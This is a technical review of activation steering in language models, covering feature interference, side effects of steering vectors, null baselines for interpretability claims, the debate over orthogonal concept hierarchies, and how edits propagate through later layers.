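Filtering works best for features that aren't active. Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU can recover three features exactly from two dimensions if only one is active. They use three unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ in the plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. When feature 1 is active, the activation is w₁ and the raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0.

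Adding w₂ to steer towards feature 2 changes the raw readings to 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The ReLU keeps the inactive feature 3 at 0, but feature 1 has lost half its value and feature 2 has risen by only half the intended amount. Adding w₃ as well would bring the activation to zero, where no decoder could distinguish three active features from none.

Networks can, in principle, clean up interference repeatedly as they compute. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises two designs for this, one that alternates computing layers with error-correcting layers and another that applies a threshold after every stage. Researchers constructed these networks by hand, so an author who argues that later layers will filter out a steering vector's interference should demonstrate it in the model being steered, at the strengths used.

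### Related concepts overlap more than chance

So far the features have been spread evenly or at random, and Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern at the output of real models. In four families of language models, the average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the model's width. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than a billion pairs, most of them unrelated, so the average could be close to chance even if related concepts overlapped heavily.

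Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined related concepts by building 28 directions from pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel", using the vectors that Google's Gemma 3 models assign to input tokens. Many pairs of directions had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, which is far above chance. In a survey, 1,750 Americans had rated words on the same scales. The higher the correlation between their ratings on two scales, the higher the cosine between the corresponding directions tended to be (r = 0.76).

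The researchers then moved a word's vector along one direction by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to call it kind. These off-target effects rose in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, with one billion parameters, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

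That experiment edited the model's input, but most steering edits later layers. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated it with 32 directions at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. If the 32 directions were orthogonal, any three principal components would explain 9.4% of their variance. The first three explained more than 45% in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. If the directions have equal length, these shares imply typical cosines of at least 0.22 and 0.15, more than ten times those between random directions.

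Off-target effects again followed the cosines between concept directions. Both off-target and intended effects were much weaker in the 70B model, which Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute to the large model's general resistance to steering. This is a good reason to report side effects relative to the intended effect, because otherwise a vector that does very little will look precise.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) suggest that models let the directions of related concepts overlap, despite having room for many nearly orthogonal ones, because the overlap is useful. They trained a small network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage from Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so their directions overlapped and the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other. Words with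 related meanings formed clusters, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

In the earlier toy models, correlated features tended to be orthogonal if there were enough dimensions, and side by side only if there weren't. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to real text, where a few broad patterns account for much of the variation. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this "structural" interference from "incidental" interference between unrelated features.

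Structural interference doesn't average out, which is a problem for theorems that treat overlap as random noise. Removing this interference may also change the concept. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the token vectors, which reduces such overlaps, the match between the model's directions and human ratings fell by about 20%. If people who call something beautiful also tend to call it kind, a "beautiful" direction that no longer overlaps with "kind" may not represent what they mean by "beautiful".

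### Measuring the side effects themselves

A table of cosines between concept directions is not enough to check a guarantee, because cosines don't reliably predict side effects. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that orthogonal directions need not act independently when someone intervenes on one of them. A larger study found that cosines are poor predictors of the side effects of ordinary behavioural steering.

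In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, including conciseness, refusal and showing initiative. They built difference-of-means vectors for these behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and kept the roughly 50 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured the effect of steering one behaviour on another as the slope of the second behaviour's rating against steering strength.

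Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. On behaviours held out from the fit, the cosine between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%. Cosine similarity with the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the effect on refusal, so a low cosine with that vector is poor evidence that a steering vector leaves a model's safety training intact.

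A more basic limitation of any similarity measure is that it gives a single number for each pair of behaviours, while the effect of steering can differ depending on which behaviour is steered. When steering towards each of two behaviours significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

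Readout directions can explain this asymmetry without any nonlinearity. Suppose behaviours A and B have steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and readout directions (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. Steering A also raises B by 0.5, while steering B lowers A by 0.5, even though the steering vectors are orthogonal. If later layers read each behaviour along its own steering vector, the two side effects would have the same sign. The measured asymmetry is therefore evidence against theorems that use one vector per concept for both steering and reading. Ong and colleagues had more success treating steering and reading separately. They estimated how a steering vector changes on its way to a later layer and compared the result with a classifier's direction for the other behaviour. This predicted the sign of 68% to 78% of the side effects that their method flagged as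 large.

Ong and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the two studies of word meanings, where side effects closely followed cosines. Differences between the experiments could explain this. The word studies edited the representation of a single word and measured the model's next word, while Ong and colleagues edited every token and rated whole replies, in which an early change can lead to later ones. About 64% of the variance in the side effects they measured followed one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. Cosines may predict side effects on the next word reasonably well but predict those on whole replies poorly.

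Random steering directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. By the n/d arithmetic, if features are evenly spread, a random vector disturbs the readings by the same total amount as any other vector of equal length. If this diffuse interference caused most of the side effects, random vectors should have caused many too. Overlap between related behaviours is a more likely cause. However, ratings of 67 broad behaviours might not reveal small losses elsewhere, such as less accurate recall of obscure facts.

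### What a paper should report

A paper that assumes orthogonality should report the cosines between its steering vector and a named list of other concepts. The author should choose the list before seeing the results and include closely related concepts and any that would be harmful to change. The largest cosine is more informative than the average. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 67 random cosines would typically be about 0.04 in absolute value, so 0.2 needs an explanation. This check would reveal overlaps such as the cosine of 0.87 between power-seeking and coordination with other AIs.

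The list should include concepts that were not used to build the vector. Subtracting a vector's projection onto the span of 66 others makes it exactly orthogonal to all of them, and in 4,096 dimensions this still leaves at least 4,030 dimensions for it to lie in. Zero cosines with those 66 concepts therefore show only that the subtraction worked, not whether the vector is orthogonal to any other concept.

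Since low cosines don't rule out side effects, the author also needs to measure the other behaviours while steering. This is practical for a single vector. Ong and colleagues' design needs 1,920 replies, from 96 prompts at five strengths with four samples each. The prompts have to give each behaviour a chance to appear, because requests to fix a bug won't reveal a change in how the model responds to dangerous questions. The author should also state the smallest side effect the experiment could have detected, which for Ong and colleagues was 0.10 to 0.12 points. Without that figure, "no significant side effects" might only mean that the experiment was too small to find them.

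## Checking whether the confirming experiment could have failed

An experiment supports a theorem's assumptions only if it would probably have come out differently had they been false. Low cosines between steering vectors don't meet this condition, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions also have low cosines. To see what would appear by default, the experimenter can run a null baseline, which means repeating the procedure on material that can't contain the effect and comparing the results.

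*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, the paper reports that a classifier trained on the activations of an untrained, randomly initialised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

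### Four baselines

| Baseline | What the experimenter does | What a similar result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | Runs the method on made-up categories | The result doesn't depend on the concept |
| Shuffled labels | Keeps the examples and group sizes but assigns the labels at random | The method produces the result from any grouping |
| Untrained weights | Uses the same architecture with random weights | The result comes from the architecture or the input text, not from training |
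| Random vectors of equal length | Adds a random vector as long as the steering vector | Any push of that size has the same effect |

A vector with random entries is an easy baseline to beat, because most of its length lies in directions along which activations hardly vary. A difference of means computed from labels assigned at random is harder to beat, but with many examples it is much shorter than a real steering vector, so the experimenter has to scale it up before comparing the two.

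The default score may be well above chance when the weights are untrained. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for small groups of activation coordinates that detect particular features, with 0.5 as the chance score, then repeated the search on untrained copies of three models.

| Model | Average score, untrained | Average score, trained | Features found in the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
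| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The untrained models score above 0.5 because tokens that start with similar vectors still have similar vectors after random layers. A score of 0.65 for the trained Mistral model would have been lower than the untrained model's score. The trained models clearly beat the baseline, but the comparison uses only one set of random weights per model, so it doesn't show how much the baseline varies. If a real result beats all R random runs, the p-value is 1/(R + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs.

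Other results have failed this kind of comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomly initialised versions of the Pythia language models. In many settings, the features from the random models scored about as well on automated tests of whether a feature has a describable meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. Even with a random projection determining when each feature was active, roughly 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

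A result that also appears in the baseline may still be real but support a different claim. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect how supervised fine-tuning changes a model's activations. The change was 15.9 standard deviations relative to the differences between training runs with different random seeds. It was 16.4 when random directions replaced the autoencoder's 32,768 trained ones. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a detectable trace, but, as the paper acknowledges, detecting it is not evidence that the autoencoder found the model's own features.

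Beating a baseline isn't enough either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score how much each part of an input contributes to the output, describes checks with random weights and shuffled labels as necessary but not sufficient. A method can pass both and still not help with a practical task.

### The causal inner product

The best-documented dispute over null baselines in this area concerns orthogonality. The angle between two word directions depends on the choice of inner product. Park and colleagues choose one that makes causally separable concepts, such as gender and language, orthogonal, and they call it a causal inner product. The orthogonality of separable concepts is therefore part of the definition. The open questions are whether a single inner product can make all separable pairs orthogonal and how to find it.

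They estimate it from the model's output vocabulary. If γ and γ′ are two directions in the space of word vectors, their inner product is

γᵀ Cov⁻¹ γ′

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. This is the same as whitening the word vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. For example, suppose a vocabulary has four words, at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, so whitening halves the horizontal coordinates. The first two words move to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.

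The justification for whitening is an assumption about vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the readout directions for language and gender, and let v₁ = Cov⁻¹γ₁ and v₂ = Cov⁻¹γ₂ be the corresponding steering vectors. Each word has a score for language, v₁·γ, and a score for gender, v₂·γ. The covariance of these scores across the vocabulary is

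v₁ᵀ Cov v₂ = γ₁ᵀ Cov⁻¹ γ₂

The right-hand side is the new inner product. "Orthogonal after whitening" therefore means "uncorrelated across the vocabulary", which is the assumed property of separable concepts. But scores for two nonsense concepts also tend to be uncorrelated, so orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence that either concept is real.

Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a causal inner product has as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, so it isn't unique. They set all of these parameters to 1 and say they have no principle for preferring this choice.

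In Llama 2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. The exceptions are more informative, because random vectors wouldn't produce the same pattern. The ten verb-form concepts overlapped with one another, as did the four language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar rules for capital letters.

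Another of their experiments has a proper baseline. For each concept, they compared the direction from one word pair with the average direction from the other pairs, and did the same for 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs agreed with the average much better than the random ones did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. That exception is reassuring because it shows that a concept could fail the test.

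### Orthogonal hierarchies, real and invented

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so pairs of words can't define it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory to such concepts. Adding the vector for "animal", ℓ(animal), should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "eagle". Their Theorem 8 states, among other things, that

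ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

so the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal refinement.

Much of this result is already in the definition. The proof shows that ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. Adding ℓ(animal) must not affect that contrast, and "doesn't affect" means "is orthogonal to" under the causal inner product, so ℓ(animal) is orthogonal to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal). The substantial assumption is that such vectors exist, which requires every animal word to have the same dot product with ℓ(animal).

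They tested the theory on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They whitened Gemma 2B's word vectors and computed a vector ℓ for each concept from the words that belong to it. The cosine between ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent) and ℓ(parent) was close to zero throughout the hierarchy. Groups of categories such as mammals, birds and fish formed simplices, the family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra.

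Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, published in the blog track of the ICLR 2025 conference, ran the same code on three kinds of material where they thought the pattern should not appear:

- emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness
- five nonsense categories of around a hundred words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly"
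- random word vectors in place of Gemma's trained ones

The plots looked much the same each time. They call the original results trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* explains why with a model that has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. Whitening makes the six token vectors orthogonal, and we can give each a length of 1. Now invent a hierarchy: a, b and c are "bleggs", the other three are "rubes", and a, b and c are also a "lant", a "nant" and a "blip" respectively. Take the average of a concept's tokens as its vector:

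ℓ(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3, ℓ(rube) = (d + e + f)/3, ℓ(lant) = a, ℓ(nant) = b

Three of the relations in Theorem 8 then hold exactly:

- ℓ(blegg) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- ℓ(blegg) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(nant)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (ℓ(blegg) − ℓ(rube)) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(nant)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The published example uses sums instead of averages, which makes the first result 1 − 3 = −2. This is a slip in the scale, and averaging repairs it. (Whitening also subtracts the overall average, which in this example leaves the token vectors with cosines of −0.2 instead of 0. The three relations still hold because the shift cancels in each difference.)

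The same argument works for any invented hierarchy. If a parent's n word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and a child has some of those words, then ℓ(child)·ℓ(parent) and ℓ(parent)·ℓ(parent) both equal 1/n, so their difference is zero whatever the words mean.

Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its word vectors orthogonal. But unrelated vectors typically have cosines of only about 0.02, so the orthogonality relations should still hold approximately. The simplices are even less surprising, because a handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form one. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane.

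### Park's reply and the final paper

Park replied online that the plot of joy and sadness didn't test the claim, because the critics had never computed a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.2246 between the vectors for sadness and joy, about ten times the typical chance value. The cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.6818. Neither pair is orthogonal, but the theory doesn't predict that they should be, since joy and sadness are both emotions and should share an emotion component.

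Adding ℓ(joy) − ℓ(sadness) promotes joy at the expense of sadness, and subtracting it does the reverse, even if the two vectors are orthogonal. So Golechha and colleagues, who had expected opposites to point in opposite directions, seem wrong to worry that steering both ways would otherwise be impossible.

Park did accept that the original experiments didn't have enough baselines. The final version of the paper, presented at ICLR 2025, includes several. In the main one, Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors, so that "dog" might get the vector for "sandwich", and recomputed the concept vectors. The table combines their results with those of Golechha and colleagues.

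| Finding with the real vocabulary | Does it also appear with random or shuffled words? |
|---|---|
| Categories form simplices | Yes |
| ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent) is nearly orthogonal to ℓ(parent), using all words | Yes |
| The same, using a separate 70% sample of words for each concept | No, the cosine is about −0.2 |
| Sibling concepts, such as "bird" and "mammal", overlap | No, they are nearly orthogonal |
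| Words left out when computing a concept's vector still match it | No, their projections are near zero |

In the second row, the paper concedes the main point of the critique. An appendix derives that point for random vectors, using an argument like the one for bleggs, and attributes it to set inclusion, meaning that every word of the child also belongs to the parent.

A further baseline replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were then far from zero, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that the orthogonality isn't just a by-product of high dimensions. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the critique, because the critics' example also relies on set inclusion, which a random parent removes. Any unrelated vectors c and p of equal length are nearly orthogonal, so (c − p)·p is about −p·p and the cosine is about −0.71.

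The split-data test in the third row is a better answer. Each concept's vector comes from its own random 70% of the words, so the child's sample is no longer contained in the parent's. The cosine stayed close to zero for the real vocabulary but not for the shuffled one.

Some arithmetic helps to interpret the −0.2. Suppose that a parent has 100 orthogonal words of length 1, that 40 of them belong to the child, and that a concept's vector is the average of its sampled words. The parent's sample has 70 words and the child's has 28, of which 19.6 are also in the parent's sample on average. Then

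ℓ(child)·ℓ(parent) = 19.6/(28 × 70) = 0.0100

ℓ(parent)·ℓ(parent) = 1/70 = 0.0143

and the cosine works out at −0.21. The shuffled result is therefore what we should expect from words that have nothing in common.

Now suppose the 100 words share a component, so that any two have a cosine of 0.2. The same calculation gives −0.05, even though the child is still an arbitrary 40 of the parent's words. (Park and colleagues use linear discriminant analysis instead of simple averages, but they describe the results as similar.) So the split-data test seems to show that words in the *parent* category resemble one another, but it doesn't show that the model represents the child as a distinct category. A baseline that keeps the real parents and picks their children at random would test this.

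The last row of the table is the strongest evidence in the paper. If the vector for "animal" exists, then animal words not used to compute it should have a projection of about 1 onto it, after scaling, and random words should have a projection of about 0. Park and colleagues found this, and with shuffled vectors the projections of the left-out words fell to about 0. The test could have failed, and it checks the assumption that Theorem 8 depends on.

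### An intervention that needed a baseline

Park and colleagues also tested steering by adding a standard-length vector for a contrast between two parent concepts and measuring the change in log-odds between pairs of words.

| Vector added | Change between the parent concepts | Child concepts | Change between the child concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
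| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over pairs of words. On average, the off-target concept changes very little, as the paper says, but for an individual pair, a change of 1.22 multiplies the odds by about 3.4.

A random vector of equal length would produce off-target changes about as small as those in the table. After whitening, the projections of word vectors onto any direction have a variance of 1 across the vocabulary. If the standard length is 1, adding any such vector therefore changes the log-odds between two random words by an amount with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

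The vectors in this experiment come from all the words in each concept, including those used to measure the effect, which could by itself explain the large changes between parents. Suppose two nonsense categories have 50 words each, with random whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions, and the steering vector is the difference between their averages, scaled to length one. Adding it changes the log-odds between a word in one category and a word in the other by about √(2 × 2048/50), or 9.1. Between two groups of words within the same category, the average change is about zero. Nonsense categories would therefore produce the same pattern as the table, with changes of similar size. Measuring the effect on words that weren't used to compute the vectors would remove this problem.

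A reader made a related point in a comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. The mammal words in the original paper's illustration of animals and mammals had helped determine both axes, so they were bound to score highly on both. The same is true of the nonsense words in the critics' plot, so the plot is good evidence against the illustration but not against the claim that concept vectors exist.

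Golechha and colleagues therefore showed that the simplices and the original orthogonality plots were not evidence for the theory. The results on left-out words and sibling concepts contradict their stronger conclusion, that the geometry provides no information specific to trained models. Park and colleagues showed that many WordNet categories have a shared direction in the output vocabulary. They have weaker evidence that refinements are orthogonal to their parents for the reason stated in the theorem.

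### A simpler source for the hierarchy

A baseline can rule out chance, but the pattern may still have a different cause from the one in the theorem. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) trace the hierarchy to how often words appear near one another. Words close together in WordNet, such as "bird" and "animal", co-occur more often than distant ones, and the excess over chance falls roughly exponentially with distance. Word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, is trained on these co-occurrences. In the idealised case, the dot product of two word vectors equals the words' normalised co-occurrence.

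For a small family tree of organisms, Nava and Wyart fitted a dot product of 1.967e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart. This gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", and 0.17 for "bird" and "fish". Let the concept vector for "animal" be the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish", and let the vector for "bird" be the word itself. Then

(ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)) · ℓ(animal) = 0.902 − 0.947 = −0.045

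and the cosine is about −0.04. Nothing in this calculation requires the animal direction to leave the type of animal unchanged, yet the refinement is nearly orthogonal to its parent. Using Park and colleagues' procedure with 70% samples, Nava and Wyart found cosines near zero both in Gemma 2B and in vectors built from the fitted curve. In the latter, the cosines weren't exactly zero even without noise.

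Their theory also makes a prediction that Theorem 8 doesn't. They prove that, in a regular tree, the main directions of variation among the word vectors should separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and finer ones later, such as birds from fish. They checked this on trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. In both word2vec and Gemma 2B, the main directions matched the prediction much better than with shuffled words. The conclusions were similar with and without whitening, so whitening can't be the source of this pattern. The explanation is less certain for Gemma than for word2vec, because nobody has extended the derivation to the way transformers learn.

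The origin of the geometry doesn't change the effect of editing the final vector, because that vector's dot products with the word vectors determine the output. But the origin matters for a guarantee, because if the hierarchy comes from co-occurrence, there is no reason to expect exact orthogonality. In that case, a theorem should allow for a small overlap and state its effect.

Neither account has much bearing on steering in the middle of a model. Park and colleagues note that their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they leave the geometry of internal layers as an open question. Golechha and colleagues add that the method needs concepts that single words can express, and it isn't clear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness that way. An author who steers sycophancy at layer 13 can't support the method by citing the orthogonality of "animal" and "mammal minus animal"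 in the output vocabulary. They would need to run the baselines on the activations at that layer.

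## Testing whether an edit at one layer has the promised effect on the output

A steering vector that passes every baseline at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B still has to act through 19 more layers before it changes a word. Each layer computes

a = h + attention(norm(h))

next h = a + MLP(norm(a))

Both lines add to the running total, so the edit is carried forward unchanged, but it also changes what each later component computes. The function *norm* rescales the activation to a standard length. Attention collects information from other tokens, and an edit can change how much weight each of them gets. The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Because it is nonlinear, one of its features may stay at zero until the edit is strong enough to activate it. After the last layer, the model normalises again, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores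 into probabilities. It then picks a token, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

### The local linear approximation

Let g(h) be the list of next-token scores that the remaining layers produce from the activation h. For small α,

g(h + αv) = g(h) + αJv + ½α²k + …

J is the *Jacobian*, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which score i changes as the j-th number in the activation increases. The vector k holds the second derivative of each score along v. Dropping the k term and all later terms gives the local linear approximation.

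The log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores, so the readout direction for that pair is the difference between their rows of J. The earlier examples used the same readout direction r for every prompt, but in a real model J depends on h, so each prompt has its own readout direction.

Normalisation alone is enough to make the approximation fail. Suppose the remaining layers do nothing except scale the activation to length one, and the output is its first coordinate. Start from (3, 4) and steer with v = (1, 0):

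| Strength α | True output | Linear approximation | With the second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.659 | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.856 | 0.764 |
| 5 | 0.894 | 1.240 | 0.664 |

At strength 5, the linear approximation predicts an output above 1, which is impossible. The output responds nonlinearly here even though the concept is represented exactly linearly, whereas Braun treats the failures of steering vectors as a sign of where the linear representation hypothesis breaks down.

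To find where the approximation breaks down in a real model, an author can compare the true change in the scores with the predicted change αJv at each strength. There is no need to compute the whole of J, because two extra runs with a small step ε are enough:

Jv ≈ (g(h + εv) − g(h − εv)) / 2ε

k ≈ (g(h + εv) − 2g(h) + g(h − εv)) / ε²

As long as the second-order term dominates the error, the relative error is about α‖k‖/(2‖Jv‖). It reaches 10% at a strength of about 0.2‖Jv‖/‖k‖, which is 0.56 in the example. The author should check this prediction by running the model at the strengths used in the experiments. The strength at which the error reaches 10% varies between prompts, so a useful figure is the highest strength that keeps the error below 10% on, say, 95% of them.

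Probabilities aren't linear even when the scores are perfectly linear. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that probabilities can rise and then fall, and this still happens with linear scores, where M(z) is the entry of Jv for token z.

Some evidence suggests that single layers are close to linear. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, report that a given layer's Jacobians at different activations are strongly correlated, across several architectures and model sizes. Part of this correlation could come from the architecture. Each layer adds what it computes to its input, so its Jacobian always includes the identity matrix, which makes Jacobians at different activations more similar. The same correlation measured in a model with untrained weights would be a suitable baseline.

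Small errors can also build up. If the linear prediction were off by 5% at each of 19 layers, the total error would be about 22% if the errors were independent, and over 150% if they all compounded in the same direction. The steering method of Skifstad and colleagues limits this problem by measuring the activation again at every layer and correcting the edit. They prove a bound on how far the activation can end up from its target, which is a dot product with the difference of means at each layer. The bound therefore applies to activations, and its relevance to the text has to be tested by experiment.

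### Angle and length

Later components normalise their input, so the effect of a given α depends on the activation's length. For example, adding (2, 0) to (3, 4) raises its cosine with the steering vector from 0.6 to 0.78, but adding (2, 0) to (30, 40) raises the cosine only from 0.6 to 0.62.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, control angle and length separately. Let s be the steering vector scaled to length one, and let q be the unit vector along what remains of h after subtracting its projection onto s. Their edit is

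h becomes β‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) q)

where γ is the new cosine with the steering vector and β multiplies the length. With γ = 0.8 and β = 1, (3, 4) becomes (4, 3).

They first trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the direction of the activation always scored within one percentage point of those given the whole activation, while classifiers given only its length were close to chance. Comparing direction with the whole activation is a weak test for most of these models. In the Llama and Qwen models, the length at the steering layer typically varied by less than 10%, so dividing by it changed little. Gemma 2 9B provides a stronger test because its activation length varied by about 50%, and its classifiers still did equally well without that information.

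Length did affect the quality of the text. The table shows averages over the models and datasets. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and the task score measures the intended behaviour.

| Cosine γ | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 1.2 times the length | Task score, same length | Task score, 1.2 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
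| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls stability. But the length matters most where steering has already made the model unusable, whether its perplexity is 83 or 152 times normal. At γ = 0.3, which gives most of the available benefit, the extra length makes almost no difference.

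They suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. A simpler possible explanation, based on the layer equations, is that the extra length helps by reducing the influence of later layers, which are responding to an unusual input. Multiplying h by 1.2 doesn't change norm(h), so the next component receives the same input and produces the same output. Adding that output to a longer vector changes the vector's direction less.

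In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the length and γ fixed but rotated q by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by about another 22%. Two edits can therefore produce exactly the same length and cosine with the concept but affect the output differently, so a proof about angles may not establish what an edit does to the output.

### Sharp directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) use second derivatives to explain why steering often moves inputs the wrong way in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. For each behaviour, they choose a token that signals it, such as "I" for a refusal that begins "I can't". Their loss is the negative log-probability of that token at the start of the reply. The *steering Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector. The sharp directions are the eigenvectors of H with the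 largest eigenvalues.

Their first proposition splits H into two parts:

H = α² × average over prompts of (JᵀCJ + R)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the next-token distribution, and R contains the second derivatives of the scores. The split follows from the chain rule and holds for any smooth network, trained or not. For a unit vector u, the first part equals the variance of the entries of Ju, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This part remains even if the scores are exactly linear in h, so a large eigenvalue may only reflect a strong first-order effect of u and doesn't show that the linear approximation of the scores has failed.

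Azizi and colleagues also say that steering backfires because the effect of sharp directions varies erratically between inputs. The proposition doesn't establish this, because H is an average over prompts. A direction with a large effect that is the same for every prompt would also be sharp. Measuring how much Ju varies between prompts would test their explanation.

The proposed remedy is to subtract the steering vector's projection onto the top 15 eigenvectors, the directions of sharpest curvature. If this removes a fraction ε of the vector's squared length, the cosine between the old and new vectors is √(1 − ε), by the Pythagorean theorem. Because the new vector has no component along those eigenvectors, the curvature along it is at most the 16th-largest eigenvalue. Both results hold for any vector and any symmetric matrix.

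They describe the benefit as a median fourfold reduction in curvature. That figure is the largest eigenvalue divided by the 16th, so it compares the worst possible cases for the two vectors. The actual steering vectors had only 1% to 5% of their squared length in the sharp directions. With 5% and a fourfold gap, the curvature along the original vector is at most

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15

times the 16th eigenvalue, which is barely above the limit for the cleaned vector. The true reduction could be larger or smaller than fourfold. Computing vᵀHv for both vectors would settle it.

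The experiments covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviours and three layers per model, or 36 conditions. When Azizi and colleagues steered with the sharp part alone, between 53% and 100% of inputs favoured the wrong token. There are three reasons not to take these rates at face value:

- They scaled the sharp part up to the length of the whole vector, which makes it about 4.5 to 10 times as long as it is in normal steering.
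- Random vectors produced rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and in 19 of the 36 conditions the sharp part did no worse than 86%.
- The rate, as they define it, counts inputs where the steered model prefers the wrong token, without subtracting what the unsteered model prefers. This could explain why the random rates are above a half.

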